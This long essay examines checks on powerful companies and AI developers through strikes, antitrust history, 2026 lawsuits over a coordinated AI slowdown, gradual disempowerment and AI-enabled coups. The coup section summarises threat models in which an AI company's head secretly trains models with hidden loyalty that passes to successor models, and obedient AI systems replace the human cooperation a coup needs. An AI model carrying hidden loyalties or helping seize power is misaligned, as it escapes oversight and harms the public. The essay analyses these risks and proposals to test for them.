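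Smaller protests have had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. When employees sat in at two Google offices in 2024 to protest against a contract with Israel's government, the police removed them and the company dismissed about fifty people. Unlike the Flint plant, which held the dies, the offices contained nothing Google needed.

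American law would give limited help to a strike over the pace of AI development. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but the Supreme Court has held that this duty does not cover some basic business decisions. A decision to train a larger model probably falls outside it too. Taft–Hartley also removed supervisors from the Wagner Act's protection, which could exclude the many senior researchers who manage other people.

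A small group of workers could still do a lot of damage to an AI company by going on strike. Few people know how to keep a very large training run going, and the company could not quickly find others with the same experience, although it will need them less as AI systems do more of the programming. But the company could keep selling the models it had already trained, whereas a carmaker has no new cars to sell when its factory stops. The strike would mainly delay the next model, so strikers who support pacing AI development would get part of what they want for as long as they stayed out.

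An AI company whose staff went on strike would fear losing ground to its competitors during the delay, just as GM feared losing buyers to Ford and Chrysler. That fear gives the staff leverage. But if the competitors move ahead, the strike slows one company and not the development of AI. To slow the industry, staff at all the leading developers would have to stop together, including those in China, where independent unions are illegal.

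## What has antitrust law done to dominant companies, and can it reach AI developers?

The staff of all the leading AI developers could probably agree to stop work together without breaking American antitrust law, but their chief executives might be committing a crime if they made the same agreement. This follows from the Sherman Act and the exceptions Congress later made to it. Congress passed the Act in 1890 to restrain the "trusts", combinations of companies that had taken control of oil, sugar and other industries.

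Section 1 of the act bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Courts decide this in two ways, according to a guide to the dispute over AI by the law firm Holland & Knight. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whether or not harm followed. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against the damage. Section 2 bans winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting competitors out ("monopolising"), but it does not stop a company from growing huge because people prefer its products.

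The Justice Department can sue or prosecute a company, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state governments can sue it. Customers and competitors who have lost money can sue too, and those who win collect three times their loss. A court can break the company up, order it to change its conduct, or make it license its patents to others. A break-up happens once, but someone has to check for years that a company is following conduct rules.

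### Standard Oil

By 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of American oil. Railways gave it secret discounts, and some also gave it part of the freight charges they collected from its competitors. Refiners who could not match its costs sold out to it. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the company's Ohio branch to leave the trust, but by 1899 Rockefeller and his partners had put the whole business under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more lenient.

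The journalist Ida Tarbell described Standard Oil's methods in a magazine series that began in 1902, and federal investigators documented the secret railway rates in 1906. The Justice Department sued that November, accusing the company of using the rates, local price-cutting and spying to keep its monopoly. On 15 May 1911 the Supreme Court ruled against Standard and gave it six months to give up its subsidiaries. The breakup produced 34 separate companies.

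The break-up made Standard's owners much richer. Each shareholder received the same proportion of every new company as they had held in Standard, which for Rockefeller was about a quarter. Standard had published so little about its business that investors did not know what its parts were worth, and the spread of cars was raising demand for petrol. Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) gives Rockefeller's fortune as about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million two years later.

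Competition was slow to arrive, because the new companies had the same owners and mostly sold in different regions. But the break-up quickly allowed a better refining method to be used. William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana company, had found a way to get about twice as much petrol from a barrel of oil, but executives in New York had refused to pay for the equipment. After the break-up, the Indiana directors could approve it themselves, and other refiners later bought licences. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about two-thirds by 1911, because Gulf, Texaco and others had grown on newly discovered Texas oil. The break-up was therefore only partly responsible for the competition that followed.

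### What AT&T's patents did for other companies

In 1949 the Justice Department accused AT&T, which ran most American telephones, of shutting other manufacturers out of the equipment market by buying nearly everything from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. The government wanted AT&T to sell the subsidiary. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military research, lobbied against a sale, and the 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T agreed to stay out of most other industries and to license its 7,820 existing patents, including those on the transistor, free of charge.

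*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, 2020) studies the settlement's effects by comparing how often later inventors built on AT&T's patents with how often they built on similar patents that nobody had to license. The settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, much of it by young and small companies, but only outside telecommunications. Competitors could now copy AT&T's telephone equipment but had almost nobody to sell it to, because AT&T kept buying from Western Electric. The researchers conclude that compulsory licensing works only where the dominant company cannot keep its licensees out of the market by other means.

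The government sued AT&T again in 1974. By then new long-distance companies such as MCI needed AT&T's local lines to reach their customers, and AT&T had reason to make that difficult. In a 1982 settlement, AT&T agreed to give up its local networks. These became seven regional companies on 1 January 1984 and no longer had any reason to favour AT&T. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Schnitzer found that American telecommunications patenting rose by about 19 per cent, and that the increase came from companies outside the old AT&T system. Much of that system later came back together. One of the regional companies, SBC, bought two of the others, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name.

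### What enforcement achieves more generally

Famous antitrust cases may not be typical. *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (2023), by Tania Babina and colleagues, covers all 3,055 antitrust suits that the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. It compares industries in states where the department sued with the same industries in other states. Where the department sued, employment rose by 5.4 per cent and the number of businesses by 4.1 per cent. Wages also rose. Sales grew by less than employment, which suggests that companies produced more and charged less. The comparison works only for industries that sell locally, so it cannot predict the effect of suing a company with customers all over the world.

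In *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (2003), Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston reviewed the landmark monopoly cases, including Standard Oil, and found little evidence that consumers had gained. They accepted that long-distance calls became cheaper after AT&T's break-up, but argued that the telephone regulator could have achieved this by ordering AT&T to give its competitors equal access to local lines. They also found little sign that suits against price-fixing had lowered prices.

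Jonathan Baker replied in *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement* (2003) that the law's main benefit is deterring companies from fixing prices. Studies of finished cases miss this effect. Periods when the government suspended the law give some idea of how large it is. From 1933 to 1935 the National Recovery Administration let industries write "codes of fair competition" without fear of prosecution. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argue in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004) that this and later labour policies kept prices and wages too high and delayed the recovery by years.

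### Lower prices or dispersed power?

Crandall and Winston judged antitrust by what it did for consumers, which is the test American courts have mostly used since the late 1970s. Robert Bork made the best-known case for this test in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Judges can hear evidence on whether a merger will raise prices, but Bork thought that if they also tried to protect small businesses, they would end up protecting inefficient ones at shoppers' expense. He had plenty of examples, including a 1966 case in which the Supreme Court stopped two Los Angeles grocery chains from merging although together they had only 7.5 per cent of the city's sales.

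The older view is that the law should stop anyone from becoming too powerful. Senator John Sherman told Congress in 1890 that a country that would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over the "necessaries of life". Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court judge, feared that giant companies would come to dominate the government. Some evidence supports this fear. The paper *Political Power and Market Power* found that American companies tend to spend more on lobbying after they merge. Lina Khan revived the older view in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) and led the FTC from 2021 to 2025.

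The two views can lead to opposite decisions about a retail chain that forces its suppliers to cut prices. Congress passed a law in 1936 to protect small shops from the discounts such chains obtained, and Galbraith complained that this kind of policy attacked the buyers who restrained big manufacturers. A check on AI companies would depend more on the older view, since an AI system could be free to use and still give its owner great power over people.

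### How the law hit workers first

In its early years, the Sherman Act often failed against companies. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the sugar trust keep 98 per cent of American sugar refining because it held that manufacturing was not commerce. Employers, meanwhile, had begun using the Act against strikes and boycotts, which could also count as agreements that restrained trade.

Dietrich Loewe made hats in Danbury, Connecticut, and refused to accept a union. In 1902 the hatters' union called a strike and asked people across the country to boycott shops that sold his hats. Loewe sued more than 200 union members individually, and a court put a hold on their savings and homes. In *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the boycott broke the Sherman Act. The case ended only in 1917, when the union movement paid Loewe more than $200,000.

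Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914, which declared that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity" and that the antitrust laws did not forbid unions. The union leader Samuel Gompers called it labour's Magna Carta, and like the original, it was ineffective at first. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not protect a union that asked workers at other companies to join a boycott. Unions had reliable protection only after another law in 1932 and a ruling in 1941.

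The exemption still has gaps. In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington who defended poor people for a fixed public fee refused new cases until the city paid them more. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that they had illegally fixed prices, because they were independent businesses, not employees. In January 2025, the FTC interpreted the exemption as covering some contractors, such as gig workers. But as a legal note on Mondaq points out, an agency's interpretation cannot create an exemption that Congress did not write.

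Workers also lose the exemption if they combine with employers to restrain trade, as the Supreme Court decided in 1945 in a case about New York electricians. So AI researchers at several companies might keep the exemption if they struck for a slower pace, but not if they planned the strike with their managers.

### Google, Meta and the arrival of AI

In October 2020 the Justice Department sued Google for paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally kept a monopoly, and announced the remedies on 2 September 2025.

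The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused. He banned exclusive deals for Google's search engine, Chrome and its AI app, Gemini, and ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors for six years. Google may still pay to be the default, although he later limited such deals to one year at a time. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

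Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". At the 2023 trial, no witness had called AI products a near-term threat to search engines. By the 2025 remedies hearings, chatbots were the main subject, and he thought their developers were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades. That made him cautious about breaking up Google when its market might soon change anyway.

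AI companies may benefit most from the data-sharing order. An OpenAI executive testified that Google had refused his company's request for access to its search results. Watzinger and colleagues' study of AT&T suggests that shared data will help most where Google cannot keep others out. That would favor chatbots, which millions of people already go to directly, over new search engines, which must still outbid Google for a place on the iPhone.

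A second judge made a similar choice in a case the government brought in January 2023 over Google's advertising technology. Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had an illegal monopoly in two of the markets that connect websites with advertisers. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), she declined on 2 September 2026 to make Google sell its advertising exchange. She instead ordered Google to work with competing tools and let website owners take their data elsewhere, with six years of monitoring.

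The FTC lost its case against Meta. It sued in December 2020 to make the company give up Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta had bought in 2012 and 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025 because the FTC had not proved that the company was still a monopoly. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends, but people now spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. They spent most of their time on videos, many from strangers and chosen by AI. Boasberg therefore counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, which made Meta's market share much smaller. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

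In both cases, AI changed the market while the litigation was still under way. A government would find it harder to win a monopolisation case against an AI developer, since several companies train frontier models and their ranking changes every few months. Even a successful suit would address only competition. A developer that trains a dangerous model on its own, without taking unfair advantage of anyone, does not break the Sherman Act.

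### The proposal to slow down together

Developers risk breaking antitrust law if they agree with one another to be careful. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute raised the idea of a coordinated pause in AI development that outsiders could verify. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited that incident on 12 September when he called for pacing, the slowdown that AI companies' staff had written about in July, but not for a complete halt. His other reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Each developer would first admit outside evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments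 would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states such as China. Amodei thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

Antitrust law complicates the second step. In one version described by Holland & Knight, any model that reaches a certain ability, such as breaking into software unaided, must pass agreed safety tests before its developer goes further. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training. A court could treat either as an agreement among competitors to limit output, which is illegal per se. Amodei knew this and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and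 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably the same day.

Six days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. Much of their evidence is the executives' own public statements, including the exchange about the waiver (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

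The subscribers may find it hard to prove that the executives agreed to anything. Competitors can legally hold the same opinion, and the Supreme Court has long allowed them to lobby the government together. The subscribers don't object to joint lobbying, even for an exemption. They must show that the companies committed themselves to one another, and Musk's remark that "Dario is right" is weak evidence of that. They must also show that they lost something. OpenAI had already paused some training after the July incident, before Amodei's essay appeared, and a company that slows down on its own doesn't violate antitrust law.

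Even a weak suit can expose a company to large losses when damages are tripled. In an invented example, if a slowdown cost 30 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, they would lose $720 million and the damages would be $2.16 billion. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to stay away from a meeting about safety. The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate the claims against it from those against the other companies and send its subscribers to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November Law360 reported that the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

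### Why the regulators refused to promise an exemption

Amodei had asked for something narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that developers approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Current and former officials of both parties reacted coolly.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that the leading companies might want both rules that keep competitors out and permission to stop competing with one another, and he doubted their sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws already covered dangerous products and contained no exception for AI.

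Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier. He thought existing law left room for safety work and said developers with a specific worry "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that companies can make their products safe without coordinating, and that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

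Kanter is right about much of what developers want to do. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, and developers could share news of a dangerous flaw in a model in much the same way. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over the waiver suggests. But Mondaq's note distinguishes such work from agreements on release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress, which determine what customers can buy and when.

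The most awkward precedent for pacing is a 1978 Supreme Court case about a professional society of engineers. The society forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not decide for itself that competition was unsafe. AI developers who agreed to pace their work would be making nearly the same argument, with much higher stakes.

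Guidance from the Justice Department would help only partly. The department could say that it will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as an article in Lawfare proposes. It also writes business review letters to companies that ask whether it would challenge a particular plan. But neither prevents private suits like the subscribers', and the department can change its mind. It relaunched the letters on 8 July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew one from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Only Congress can give firm protection. The Defense Production Act already protects companies that cooperate under an agreement the government sponsors and supervises, and medical suppliers used it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

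*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, contains the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance. One opponent of an exemption wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

### Is pacing a safety measure or a cartel?

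A small example shows why it is difficult to tell. Two developers each have a new model, which they can release now or test for six months. If both make the same choice, they earn 50 each. If only one releases now, it earns 80 and the other 20. Each untested release has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs each company 100 and everyone else 1,000. After subtracting the expected cost of accidents, the companies earn:

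| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 15, B 75 |
| **A releases now** | A 75, B 15 | A 40, B 40 |

Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 40 each. If they agreed to test first, each would earn 50, and everyone else would avoid an expected loss of 100. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may prevent such agreements.

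Now suppose the models are perfectly safe, but waiting saves each company 20 in computing costs. If both wait, they earn 70 each instead of 50. They would want this agreement even more than the first one, although it protects nobody and makes customers wait six months for a better model. The developers' enthusiasm for pacing is therefore weak evidence that it would make anyone safer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that their motive is to save money. It notes that OpenAI and Musk's company were losing money, and that pacing would let them spend less without fear that a competitor would overtake them.

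Evidence from other industries suggests that competition can make products either safer or more dangerous. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, 2013) found that after patients in England gained the right to choose a hospital, death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Competition helped patients because they wanted safe care, but drivers wanted to pass the test even if other people had to breathe the fumes. Frontier AI partly resembles both cases, because customers will avoid a model that deletes their files, but most of the harm from an attack like the one on Hugging Face falls on people who never bought the product.

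Companies have also used safety as an excuse. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the American electrical code, which many local governments adopt as law. They claimed plastic was a fire risk, recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and won the vote by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court later held the largest of them liable. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that reduced pollution, a coordinated slowdown that made the public less safe.

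Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes a related objection to Amodei's plan. Anthropic volunteered to admit outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. A rule that costs every developer the same amount burdens small developers more. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share this worry. The worry is strongest for developers of open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic on price. It would matter less if the rules covered only the few companies that spend billions of dollars on training.

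In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when it proposed that everyone slow down. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. These critics leave room for a slowdown on terms set by someone other than the developers.

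An agreement among American companies would also not bind companies that did not sign it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, both players would like to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. The laggard stops only when it too comes to see the catastrophe as bad enough, and denying it computer chips does not change its view. Amodei's plan relies heavily on limiting China's access to chips, so if the model is right, the plan may do too little to persuade Chinese developers that they are also in danger.

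### From an agreement to a law

In November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a five-part law that includes audits, limits on how far AI systems may improve themselves, and rules on the pace of development. This would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law have not conspired with one another. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes and supports these passages. They partly answer Ferguson, because a company trying to shut out competitors would normally want federal law to protect it from stricter state rules and liability.

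On 12 November four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in San Francisco to stop them from developing or releasing new models. The groups argue that developing or releasing them endangers the public and breaches California's unfair competition law (Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*). Four of the five companies are also being sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A judge may hesitate to halt a whole industry under a law that mostly deals with dishonest business practices. But if the non-profits won, all the companies would have to stop at once, without needing one another's consent.

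## What happens to these checks if the powerful no longer need people's work?

General Motors gave way in 1937 because it could not make cars without the workers occupying its plants, and William III accepted Parliament's terms because he needed its taxes. A power holder that can get the same work or money from machines has less reason to give way. President Reagan could dismiss the striking air traffic controllers in 1981 because he had enough substitutes to keep most flights running. AI systems could replace far more kinds of workers, including the soldiers and officials every government relies on.

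### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this worry. It describes a process in which people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or AI abilities suddenly leaping ahead.

They start by observing that markets and governments mostly produce things people want, although nothing guarantees it. People have also bought and sold slaves in markets, and governments have murdered their own citizens.

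These institutions stay useful to people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people to function. A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and some of them will resist or leave if it treats them badly enough. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people even more than voting does, and they think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

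The argument depends on both forces weakening as AI takes over the work. People without jobs cannot strike, and without wages they have less influence over what companies make. A machine built to obey would fire on a crowd when ordered to, which police officers sometimes refuse to do. AI systems could also follow existing bad incentives more effectively, for example by helping a company that profits from screen time keep people watching longer.

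Losses in one area then cause losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying for lighter regulation, which makes it richer still. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but no longer influence any important decision, and a worst one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. The researchers think the loss of influence would be practically irreversible and admit that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent it.

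The process can happen without anyone intending harm. A manager who insists on human oversight may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a general who insists on human soldiers may fear losing a war. But the process depends on AI continuing to improve until it can do nearly everything better than people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that nothing will interrupt this progress. A war over computer chips could interrupt it, and so could the pacing that Amodei proposed.

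Other critics doubt that machines would end up with the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts part of the argument, including that harmful ideas could spread further once a society no longer needs its people to be productive. But it argues that the convincing versions of the scenario involve either AI systems that pursue their own goals or a small group of people gaining power over everyone else. A reader in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* also found the danger of concentrated human power better supported than the complete disempowerment of humanity. Most people would lose their influence either way, but whether people or machines hold the power matters for choosing a check, because a court can still punish a human owner.

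### What happens to a strike when machines do half the work

The rule for concessions, p × L > C, shows how quickly leverage can disappear. In the earlier example, a power holder with a 40 per cent chance (p) of losing $100 million (L) gave way, because conceding cost only $30 million (C). Suppose AI systems now do half the work, and a strike would therefore cost half as much. The expected loss is

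0.4 × $50 million = $20 million

which is less than the cost of conceding, so the power holder refuses. The strikers may be as angry and united as before.

| Share of work AI does | Loss from a strike (L) | Expected loss at p = 0.4 | Chance of action (p) needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $40 million | above 30% |
| 25% | $75 million | $30 million | above 40% |
| 50% | $50 million | $20 million | above 60% |
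| 70% | $30 million | $12 million | cannot win |

In this example, the workers lose their advantage once AI does a quarter of the work. If AI did 70 per cent of it, even a strike that every worker was certain to join would cost no more than the concession.

Real losses may not fall so smoothly. A warehouse that has automated everything except loading the lorries still stops when the loaders strike, and a few loaders can organise more easily than a thousand packers. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that manual workers may gain leverage for a time because their jobs are harder to automate. She hopes people would use that time to strengthen their institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model in which wages similarly rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

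AI can also lower p. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post from July 2026, points out that governments once needed many informants and police to watch a population. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informants, for a country of 16 million people. Software that can read everyone's messages needs far fewer helpers, and a government that finds a strike's organisers early can stop others from joining.

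But C may fall too. A government or company that AI has made much richer may barely notice the cost of a generous payment to everybody. If L is $50 million and p is still 0.4, it will concede anything that costs less than $20 million. So people might keep receiving money long after they have lost the power to obtain things the power holder values more, such as a say over the AI systems.

### Elections that decide very little

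Hadshar describes a future United States where the powerful no longer need people's work. Americans still vote, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems. The large technology companies that supply these systems have biased them towards politicians who approve of what the companies do. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over how much the state will pay people. Voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else reads and believes.

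Politicians in this scenario still fear voters, but only over the size of the payments. Hadshar does not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote, because doing so would be unpopular and the people in charge would have little need to.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives an invented example of how such a decision might go. By 2032 AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The government's economic models, which run on that company's technology, predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States. Citizens ask their AI advisers, most of which come from the two merging companies, and hear persuasive arguments that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal is quietly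 dropped.

Each step is plausible, but the story depends on voters and officials missing something that many people already look for. Most Americans were suspicious of AI in 2026, and opponents of data centres won nearly every local ballot measure on them. Hadshar replies that people may care more about other things, such as their payments or the rights of AI companions they have grown attached to. The data-centre votes only partly counter her argument, because people could see the buildings and expected higher electricity bills, whereas a bias in the software that screens candidates would have no such visible effects.

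### Taking power without helpers

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. In March 1920 troops occupied Berlin, and their political leader, Wolfgang Kapp, declared himself chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. A general strike cut off the city's electricity and transport. Kapp gave up after four days, although his soldiers still held the streets.

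Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the powerful's need for other people's cooperation. A head of state might have the army and civil service use AI systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI company might secretly train its models to serve him, and those models could pass on this hidden loyalty to the models they help build. Or a few people might have sole access to a system far better than anyone else's at hacking or planning, and use it to take control from others.

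Large projects have needed many people. *Extreme power concentration* cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million to run its business. Any of these workers could leave, talk to a journalist or refuse an order, which obedient machines would not do. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared a revolt. An army of obedient machines would remove that fear as well.

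A coup does not require a fully automated army. Hadshar notes that a single battalion has sometimes been enough, because the rest of the army believed the plotters had already won. Automation would make a small force more dangerous, but human soldiers have not always been reliable protection against coups. Armies also tend to buy new technology slowly.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want independent experts to test the systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best systems. Governments may object to machines that refuse orders. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic in September 2026 regarded training Claude to refuse certain military tasks as manipulating the product. A refusal written into law, and known to the army before it buys the system, would be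 easier to defend than one that only the supplier chose.

### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

The bargain between William and Parliament suggests that rulers who need taxes have to share power, but it was only one case. *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (Michael Ross, 2004) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries tended to become more democratic when their governments raised taxes without providing more in return. Taxes that paid for better services had no such effect, so people seem to demand a say when they think they are getting a bad deal.

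Jonathan Weigel found more direct evidence in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). The government of Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods would receive a property tax campaign. Residents of the chosen neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an assessment of the government's work. Because the choice was random, the campaign very likely caused the difference. But the study measured what citizens demanded, and a government with another source of money could ignore those demands.

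The evidence on armies is mostly about taxes on the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries. Those that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than those that did not. Britain's top rate of income tax went from about 8 per cent in 1914 to more than 50 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think voters accepted the argument that if the state conscripted poor men to fight, it should also tax the rich more heavily.

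Some countries also widened the vote during or just after a war. Britain gave it to nearly all men and many women in 1918, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was sending men to Vietnam who were too young to vote. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had enormous armies, and their soldiers had no say in government.

The period after mass armies shrank may be a better guide to the effects of AI. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer needed as soldiers. Top tax rates in both countries later fell a long way, for many reasons besides the end of conscription. This is consistent with people keeping their formal rights long after they lose leverage, while concessions that cost the powerful money become harder to defend.

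Oil is the closest comparison, because it can pay for a government without much help from the population. Kulveit and colleagues call governments that live on such income "rentier states". In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in wealth. Their governments could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces.

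Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can mislead. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and Saudi Arabia was a monarchy without elections before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They found no such pattern, and in some of their tests, more resource income went with more democracy. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already one of the world's largest oil exporters.

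Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the long period as a whole hides a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments took over the industry, and from about 1980 oil income did appear to keep authoritarian rulers in power. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the government itself can live on the money. In 2026 most of the income from AI goes to private companies, so AI is closer to oil in the earlier period, when the main danger was the companies' influence over governments. A heavy tax on AI could move a country towards the later situation, in which the government can live on the income.

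Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. Hadshar offers two explanations. Norway's institutions may have been strong enough before the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for other democracies. Or Norway may have stayed democratic because it depends less on oil. She estimates very roughly that oil provides 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. AI could eventually provide nearly all of a government's revenue, in which case Norway's experience would be less reassuring.

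Rulers have also depended on people's work without sharing power with them. The cotton economy of the American South relied on enslaved people who had no rights, and the Gulf states rely on migrant workers who have few legal protections. Neither group has been able to organise or leave safely. Work gives people leverage only if they can withhold it, so Kulveit and colleagues probably overstate how much depending on workers makes rulers share power.

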